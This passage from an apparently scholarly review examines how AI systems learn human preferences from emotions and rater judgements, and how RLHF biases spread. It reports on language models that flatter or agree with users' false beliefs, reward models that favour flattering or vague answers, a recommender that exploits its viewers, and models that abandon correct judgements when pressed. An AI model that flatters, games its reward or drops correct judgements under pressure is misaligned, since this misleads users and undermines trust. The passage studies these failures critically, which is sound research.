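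A machine would need such a theory too. In the formula, the probability of an expression given a desire has the same role as the planner has for actions. A learner that assumed people smile when they are frustrated would infer the opposite desires from the same faces, and seeing more faces would not correct the error. Emotional expressions add a new kind of evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies because expressions are also behaviour.

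The situation can change what a face means. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* gives a standard rule for combining the two:

$$P(e \mid s,f) \;\propto\; \frac{P(e \mid s)\,P(e \mid f)}{P(e)}$$

Here e is the emotion, s the situation and f the face. Suppose that joy and distress are equally common, that the probability of distress given only a tearful face is 80%, and that the probability of joy given only a championship win is 95%. For a tearful champion, the rule gives joy a probability of 83%. But the paper finds that people combine faces and situations only to a limited extent, and that how well they do so varies with the emotion and the observer. A learner trained to match human readings of emotion would pick up these inconsistencies.

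### What different emotions reveal

Particular emotions may distinguish between values that could explain the same choice. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who splits may dislike taking more than a fair share, want to look generous on television, or expect the other player to split.

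Houlihan and colleagues' model infers from a player's choice how much the player cares about money, fairness and reputation. It then compares the result of the game with what the player wanted, what the player expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. From these comparisons it predicts how strongly an observer will expect the player to feel each of 20 emotions. For example, observers expect a player who split and lost everything to feel envy and contempt, and a player who stole the whole pot to feel guilt.

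The model's predictions agreed well with those of 1,512 observers, scoring 0.854 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.762 when the researchers stopped the model from inferring a player's values from the choice, and to 0.663 when money was the only factor in the model. People evidently think emotions such as envy and guilt depend on social values.

Houlihan and colleagues reason from values to emotions, but a preference learner would need to reason from emotions to values. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) treats both directions as parts of one everyday theory of emotion. If a player's face showed envy after a loss, a learner could infer that the player minds ending up behind the opponent as well as missing out on the money, which the choice to split would not have revealed.

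However, the study compared the model with observers and did not measure what players felt. Houlihan and colleagues cite an earlier result about real feelings. People rated 6,000 real-life events on 25 features, such as whether someone got what they wanted, and a simple program used the ratings to guess which of 14 emotions the person had reported. It was right 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Knowing how someone sees an event therefore helps a great deal in predicting their emotion, but the prediction is still wrong about half the time.

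### Machines that learn from faces and pulses

Some systems use people's reactions as a training signal. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's faces while they watched a program perform a task badly. The researchers trained a neural network to predict facts about the task from these reactions, such as how much reward the program had just received or whether its action was the best one available. A learner can then use those predictions to improve at a task without asking anyone for ratings.

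In tests, the network could infer from recorded faces which events in the training task were better than others, and could use live faces to improve the program's behaviour. It could also use people's reactions to judge the movements of a robot handling objects, a task it had not trained on. This last result is the most useful for preference learning, because a mapping that worked only in the original task could not be used to learn about new goals.

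Like the known-rewards algorithm of Shah and colleagues, the first stage needs a task whose reward the researchers already know. It also assumes that people's facial reactions work the same way from one task to the next. A viewer who winces when a robot drops a cup may also wince at a loud noise, so the learner has to connect each reaction with the event that caused it.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the pulse instead of the face. The body prepares for danger before any harm is done, for example when a driver takes a bend too fast, but ordinary reinforcement learning may give a simulated car no feedback until it crashes. McDuff and Kapoor trained a reward function on pulse measurements linked to the fight-or-flight response, so the car also received feedback about situations that would make a person nervous. The car learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

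Sotala describes a similar result from Marinier and Laird, who gave a simulated agent simple emotions that evaluated its progress. The agent learned faster than one that got feedback only on reaching its goal. In both cases the emotion helps because it comes early and often. This makes it good evidence about where a situation is heading, but people don't have to value the nervousness itself. A racing pulse is also ambiguous, since people's hearts beat faster on roller coasters they want to ride.

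### Feelings that mislead

Emotions can attach to the wrong object. Sotala mentions someone who was assaulted on a street and later feels afraid at the thought of walking there. The fear may be a sensible warning, or it may last for years after the danger has gone. A bad mood can also affect an unrelated judgement, as when an irritable rater marks down a good answer.

Emotions are also often brief. Someone furious about an email may want to send a cruel reply and be glad an hour later not to have sent it. A learner that measured preferences while the person was angry would get a different result from one that waited.

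Anyone who profits from strong feelings also has a reason to provoke them. Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender learned to exploit its viewers' weaknesses, and an audit of Twitter found a related problem among real users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. They asked the users about the emotions in both sets and which tweets they wanted to see.

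The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the tweets shown were less angry and hostile. But this ranking might also have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see opinions they share.

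The audit is good evidence against treating an emotional reaction as a request for more of whatever caused it. An angry reaction may still reveal something the user values. Someone who replies furiously to a report of cruelty probably cares about the victims, and a system could serve that concern by suggesting a way to help them. A ranking built for engagement instead shows the user more reports of cruelty. Ranking by stated preferences corrects this mistake, though people may also describe themselves as calmer and more open-minded readers than they are.

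### Whether a feeling justifies itself

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that even a system that could measure everyone's emotions perfectly could not conclude from those measurements how it ought to act. They call that step the naturalistic fallacy, which is close to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". For example, even if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical.

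We could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that people don't want machines to have all the values they observe in others, since those include some cheating. Kim and colleagues would rather base a machine's values on principles such as honesty and fairness, and use observation to learn the facts to which those principles apply. Their objection is stronger against a system that copies what people do than against one that uses emotion to find out what would satisfy a particular person. But the argument for the second system still needs the premise that satisfying the person is good.

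A forum post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, tries to avoid the problem by defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave us. It presents this definition as a specification for engineers and makes no claim about moral truth. But evolution also gave people a love of sugar and fat, which suited their ancestors and now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. When there is no easy fix, the post proposes that a machine discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. The origin of the appetite therefore doesn't decide whether to satisfy it. One commenter added that loyalty to one's own tribe also evolved, so the definition could favour tribalism.

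Evolutionary debunking arguments go further and use the origin of a value as a reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate them with a hypothetical pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it either way. The debunking argument compares natural selection to the pill, because selection favoured feelings that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those feelings matched any moral truth.

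Some of these arguments are local and target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. Others are global and target all moral values. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that they succeed. They argue that a system built to learn human values will have to deal with these arguments.

An IRL system could learn our values perfectly, including our favouritism towards our own group, and later abandon some of them after encountering a debunking argument. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base an important decision on how an adult without special training would respond to such an argument, so RLHF on ordinary tasks offers little protection. They would rather systems change their values too little than too much, provided that people can correct the systems later. A mistaken change could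 make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct change would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

How much debunking an emotion weakens it as evidence depends on what it is supposed to be evidence of. Someone who learns that evolution gave them a taste for sugar still enjoys honey, and their enjoyment is still good evidence that they like it. But if someone feels disgust at a stranger's harmless habit and concludes that the habit is wrong, tracing the disgust to ancient diseases does weaken the conclusion. Debunking can also indirectly affect a system that aims only to give people what they want because, as Dale and Saad point out, people may prefer to drop a value once they learn where it came from.

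### Replies in defence of emotion

One defence of emotion is that debunking arguments also threaten calmly reasoned values. The global arguments of Joyce and Street, which Dale and Saad summarise, apply to every moral value that evolution helped to shape, including a sense of fairness that someone has thought about for years. A critic who accepts them can't discard feelings and keep principles. Some philosophers reject these arguments on the grounds that they would also undermine beliefs outside morality.

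Defenders of local arguments can answer that evolution did not shape all values equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, for instance, argue that an evolutionary explanation undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. This would favour some reasoned values over some emotional ones, but only if impartial concern is independent of the evolved sympathy it resembles. An evolutionary origin is therefore not enough to rule emotion out, though this doesn't show that any particular feeling is reliable.

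The other defence is that we can check whether an emotion fits its object. According to the appraisal theories that Sotala describes, an emotion results from evaluating a situation. Sadness, for example, may follow from judging that something valuable has gone for ever. Such judgements can be wrong. A man may be angry with a colleague because he thinks she took the credit for his work, when in fact she praised him to their manager. His anger doesn't fit what she did, so a learner with this information can ignore his wish to punish her and still infer from his anger that he wants recognition. Wu and colleagues' model could support this kind of correction because it infers what a person believes separately from what the person wants.

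Checking for fit therefore answers part of the complaint that feelings can be misdirected or manipulated. It works best when the mistake is about facts, such as what the colleague did or whether the street is still dangerous. But sadness also implies that the lost thing was worth having, and nobody can check that without already knowing what is valuable. The smoker may already know exactly what cigarettes do to her and how hard it is to quit, so correcting her factual beliefs need not remove her craving or her regret. Which of the two feelings is fitting depends on whether the cigarette is worth having.

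## Biases in the human judgements that train language models

Developers who train a language model on thousands of human comparisons rarely know why a rater made a particular choice. If they suspect that raters share a bias, they can give the affected comparisons less weight, model the cause of the bias, or build the bias into the training objective. Much of the recent evidence on how such biases spread concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users even when the users are wrong.

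### How training can amplify a taste for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the bias through two stages. Raters' choices first determine whether agreeing answers earn a higher reward than corrections. Training then pushes the language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y with probability

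$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp(s\,r(y))$$

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before this training, r(y) is its learned reward, and s is the strength of the push.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model scores agreement ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher. With the same rater bias, the trained model then agrees 27% of the time at s = 1 and 65% of the time at s = 5. The change is much smaller if the original model almost always corrects the user. If it agreed 0.1% of the time, the trained model still agrees less than 1% of the time at s = 5.

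Training on judgements that mostly favour agreement does not always make a model more sycophantic. When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but choose the correcting answer 99 times out of 100 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, and training reduces sycophancy.

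Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic where correcting answers had.

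Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. If so, independent raters would reduce the bias, unless they also found agreement kinder.

### How much of it comes from the raters

Agreement is often the right response, so counting how often people prefer it overstates the bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore also assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It used a language model to grade the answers in three sets of human preference data. In an earlier check, this grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of examples.

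In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different language models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in comparisons where the user was right.

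The datasets differed more when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits the conjecture about shared mistakes, because Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it. The result does show that human raters' preference for agreement can vary.

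Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy outside the human data. They trained a small model on scores from an automated judge told to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. This model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to suppress those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Without further training, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

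Reward models can also exaggerate raters' tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. These features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

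The reward models exaggerated a preference already present in the raters' data. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. In the rewriting test, the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. But people often liked the structured versions too, and the models disagreed with them less on this feature than on any other. The appropriate target is therefore the rate at which people prefer a feature, which for lists is well above zero.

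Corrections can reduce a bias, but they can also remove something annotators value. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled worse. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed their general accuracy. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

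Agreement is similarly hard to isolate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had identified the right answer no longer chose it after a user suggested a wrong one. Removing the internal signal that separated agreement from disagreement cut this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one test, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for a different model on another test.

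Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and return the model to agreeing 20% of the time. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But to apply it, developers need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, even when an answer only implies it.

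### Giving suspect judgements less weight

The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* leaves the raters' choices as they are but trusts some less than others. For each comparison, Horter, Markham and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set the rationality parameter for that comparison to

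$$\beta = \text{logistic}(k(\theta - D)) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A choice with a D of 0.5 therefore gets a β of 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, while a choice with a D of 0.3 gets about 0.95.

This lets a minority of good judgements outweigh a majority of bad ones. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If D is 0.5 for the first three choices and 0.3 for the last, the biased choices together weigh about 0.14 at the start of training, against 0.95 for the correct one. With any fixed positive β, the biased answer would win three to one.

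The estimate D concerns the chosen answer, not just the question. In a well-known puzzle, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who answers correctly has given an especially useful judgement, and a method that distrusted every answer to the puzzle would waste it. The trained model was right 9.4% of the time when the researchers judged only the question, and 54.6% of the time when they judged only the chosen answer.

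They tested the full method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases, each with one correct and one biased option. The training data contained three biased labels for every correct one. After training, the language model chose the correct option on 67.6% of new questions, up from 42.4% before training. Models trained with a fixed β did so on about 2%. The method did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness.

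The researchers generated the biased labels without human raters and decided in advance which answer was correct. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known answer, but not that it can find out what someone wants. The method also needed some correct labels, because a low β reduces the influence of a biased choice without reversing it. Accuracy fell from 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels to 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one. On a smaller dataset, the method clearly beat a fixed β, but its gain of 8.3 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

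The method also depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed-β version by over 80 points. For the four that the judge detected little better than chance, it improved by one point at most. For each bias in the larger dataset, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples to correct judge scores that pointed the wrong way, and they chose θ and k by checking which values best separated correct from biased preferences.

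Horter and colleagues worry that it could be paternalistic to let a language model decide what people really prefer, against their explicit feedback. In defence of their approach, they say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model trained on people's errors in these situations could pass them on to users who accept its answers with little questioning.

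That reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, because a rater who understood the logic would probably want to correct the answer. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, one of the biases in the smaller dataset. Someone who finishes a dull novel because she has already read half of it may be wasting more time, or she may care about finishing what she starts. Experiments can show that past effort affects her choice, but calling the effect an error requires a normative assumption. In this method, that assumption comes from the language model, and nobody asks the rater whether she agrees.

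### When raters do not notice the difference

Developers could instead ask what produced a misleading judgement. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) starts from raters' limited time and attention. Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious mistake that few of them notice. Standard reward learning treats both cases as near-ties, although the mistake may be what developers most need to know about.

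In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after careful thought. Here β measures how much of that difference gets through to the choice, and it can vary from one comparison to the next. The term η covers influences that have nothing to do with Δ, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format.

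Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority of raters choose the better answer in every comparison. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A and C are long and look alike, so raters comparing them often miss C's mistake, which is obvious when they compare C with B. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, because B's large majority over C counts for more than A's two small majorities.

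Collecting more votes of the same kind would not fix the ranking. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and the other influences, just as they couldn't separate a strong taste from careful choosing in the tea and coffee example. Even when attention is known and there are no other influences, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better, and if voters pay no attention to the relevant difference, no number of votes is enough.

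Real votes contain some of the inconsistency that the model predicts. Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models and measured how much of the pattern was circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The circular share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance. That difference was enough to rule out any single set of scores as a full explanation, although the best single set still fitted closely. Differences in taste could also have produced the circles, because the votes came from many people asking different questions.

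Measuring how people decide could supply information that their choices leave out. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice was good evidence of which bar was closer but almost no evidence of how much closer. Response times were better evidence of the size of the difference. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, though they may have looked at it longer because they were already inclined to choose it.

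Preference data are harder to interpret than data on angles. A rater who overlooks a mistake may decide quickly and confidently, so a short response time does not necessarily mean that the better answer was obvious. Still, Xing's account of the cause suggests a different remedy from the one Horter and colleagues use. Giving inattentive votes less weight limits the damage but does not reveal the mistakes that raters missed. Raters need more time, or help checking the answers, to catch those mistakes.

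### When raters share a bad day

A rater's emotional state could also affect which answers get rewarded. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained distress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The distress could come from the conversations they rate, or from other work such as sorting violent and abusive material.

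Suppose a calm rater prefers the more validating of two answers with probability p₀, and distress raises this by δ. If raters make a fraction f of their judgements in that state, the average preference is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average rises to 53%. Like any systematic bias, this shift doesn't shrink as developers collect more judgements under the same conditions, even if each rater's distress is independent of the others'.

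Shared working conditions create a separate problem by making raters' judgements correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The average shift is still 3 points, but it is harder to measure. Agreement among raters is also a poor check on quality here, since shared strain may cause them to agree.

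If raters choose the validating answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer an extra reward of about 0.12. Under the ideal formula for training, a training strength of s = 10 would then multiply the answer's odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A small shift in the ratings could therefore visibly affect a language model.

These figures show how the mechanism would work but do not measure its size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their values for f, δ and the correlation as illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities in RLHF. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Public records do not show whether the same workers also compare language models' answers, or whether strain changes their choices if they do.

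They therefore propose an audit that would give language models 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how soon it suggests practical help. If their hypothesis is right, the models would give unusually strong validation on the distressing prompts and ordinary answers to the neutral ones. That pattern would not show that distressed raters caused it, because a company might have trained for warmth on purpose. Testing the cause would require records of what raters saw and when, or an experiment comparing ratings under different conditions.

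If the effect exists, it is unclear whether developers should remove it. A distressed rater may overvalue comfort and undervalue advice that would help more later. But the same rater may also understand better than a calm one what a distressed user needs to hear first. The rater's judgements would then be evidence about what such users want, and a developer who corrected for distress everywhere would lose that evidence. The developer could instead use these judgements to train responses to people in distress, and exclude them from training on unrelated tasks, such as answering questions about tax forms.

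### A training objective shaped like prospect theory

The most direct way to build a human bias into training is to put it in the mathematics of the objective. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer, whereas most others need comparisons. It adjusts the language model to minimise

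$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(b\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if answer } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(b\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The implied reward r is the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give answer y to prompt x since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model now gives. σ is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, and b sets how quickly it flattens. λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable answers. The term λ_y is whichever of the two applies, and it only keeps the loss from going below zero.

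The curve reproduces the diminishing effect of larger gains and losses. With b at 0.1 and λ_D at 1, the value of a desirable answer rises from 0.50 at the reference point to 0.73 when r is 10 higher, 0.88 when r is 20 higher and 0.95 when r is 30 higher. The ratio of λ_U to λ_D represents loss aversion separately, and would be 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's formula.

In 2024, KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO) on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. DPO is a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO could still outperform DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. *MR-Align* (2025) later adapted KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and Raheja and Pochhi list KTO among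 the standard alternatives to RLHF for feedback that comes as simple approval or disapproval.

This success does not show that language models should share people's aversion to losses. By default, KTO sets λ_D and λ_U to the same value, which removes the aversion. After allowing for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best results usually came from weighting desirable answers the same as undesirable ones or up to 1.5 times as heavily. When they gave undesirable answers twice the weight, which is close to the human ratio, the score on difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They suggest that weighting undesirable answers more heavily might suit tasks such as preventing toxic language, but their reason is how serious failure is in those tasks, not how strongly users feel about losses.

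The shape of the curve mattered more. Replacing it with a straight line reduced the reasoning score to 6.1%. One explanation in the paper is that the curve can protect the model from bad data, which has little to do with how people value things. Because the curve is nearly flat at both ends, KTO almost ignores an answer that people marked as good but that the model has become very unlikely to give, and some of those marks will be mistakes.

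Loss aversion in KTO is best understood as an adjustable setting within a convenient formula. To treat it as part of people's values, developers would have to measure how much more a bad answer bothers users than a good one pleases them, then keep that ratio even if test scores fell. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this kind of measurement to future work, and say that a function based on monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

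A human-like objective does not correct errors in the feedback either. When raters disagree about two answers, KTO with its default weights raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the other answer. If three of four raters approve of a flattering answer and the fourth prefers an honest correction, KTO moves the model towards flattery.

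## Whether a bias-free preference exists to be recovered

The noisy-rational model and the models that correct for biases both assume that people have a stable preference underneath their errors. But people sometimes form an opinion only because somebody asks for one. In those cases, there may be no stable preference to recover by removing the errors.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish raters who have a real preference from raters who construct one on the spot and raters who have none but answer anyway. They looked for all three in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' answers. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which suggests no preference. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model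 a score of 87 and later 54. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which of these the rater thinks of first.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as having no preference behind them and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful requests were, about 71% of the scores for equivalent requests differed by 15 points or less.

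The more consistent half of the raters in the second dataset rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since a person can be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

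They accept that variable answers can still be informative. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference that may be worth learning. But a rater who answers at random and one who always follows the wording of the question can each choose A half the time. The Boltzmann model treats both as indifferent, although changing the wording would change only the second rater's answers.

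Strong preferences seem to last longer than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Preferences also vary with the medium. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them.

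### Secretly swapped choices

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in 50 people who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had chosen on a new page and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the participant's choice.

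Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants who didn't object may still have had a preference. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant's justification still described the answer they had originally chosen. In 42 it described the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. Some participants may have forgotten what they read or trusted the website more than their memory. Nine who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. These were also weak preferences about unfamiliar text, so we can infer little from the result about how firmly people hold their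 deepest values.

Other experiments that Wu cites are better evidence that stating a preference can help create it. When researchers swapped people's choices between faces, the false choices influenced the ones people made later. When they secretly reversed answers about politics, some people changed how they intended to vote.

The 91% is not an error rate for RLHF data either, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, and ordinary rating platforms don't swap anything. Wu studied the effect of wrong labels separately, by randomly reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on them. The reward margin is the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% halved it for a model with 2 billion.

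Pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, hardly changed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. If 90% of raters prefer one answer, reversing 16.3% of the labels reduces that share to 77% and the answer's reward advantage from 2.2 to 1.2, but the answer still ranks first.

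Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss of information. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used the damaged reward models to pick the best answer to each. With half the labels reversed, the picks scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

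The damage also depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. If unstable preferences are concentrated in close comparisons, reversing labels at random understates the problem. But reversing every close comparison overstates it, because a rater with no preference would get about half of them right by chance.

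Replacing the raters with language models would not guarantee stable judgements. Wu told 13 models that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model gave up its original choice about 91% of the time.

### The search for an inner rational agent

Economists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Behavioural welfare economics judges policies by the preferences people would have if they made no errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to work out what the inner agent wants.

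One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others first received the mug and then said whether they would sell it back at each price, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

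Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much healthier the fruit would be. If there is one correct way to weigh pleasure against health, SuperReasoner can calculate the answer. If there isn't, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front, and there is no hidden preference for an economist to find.

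The same argument applies to learners that correct for attitudes to risk. In 2001, some economists proposed a way for doctors to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor would fit prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers, then remove the loss aversion and the distorted weights on probabilities. Infante and colleagues object that this treats the weights as false beliefs. Someone who has just heard that a risk is 1% will say it is 1% if asked, but may still care about it more than expected utility theory allows. Similarly, a driver who is extra cautious around pedestrians isn't necessarily making a mistake.

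They accept that people make mistakes, such as paying more than they need to when two companies sell the same electricity. They also accept that a doctor may need to tidy up a patient's inconsistent answers before using them in a calculation, provided nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

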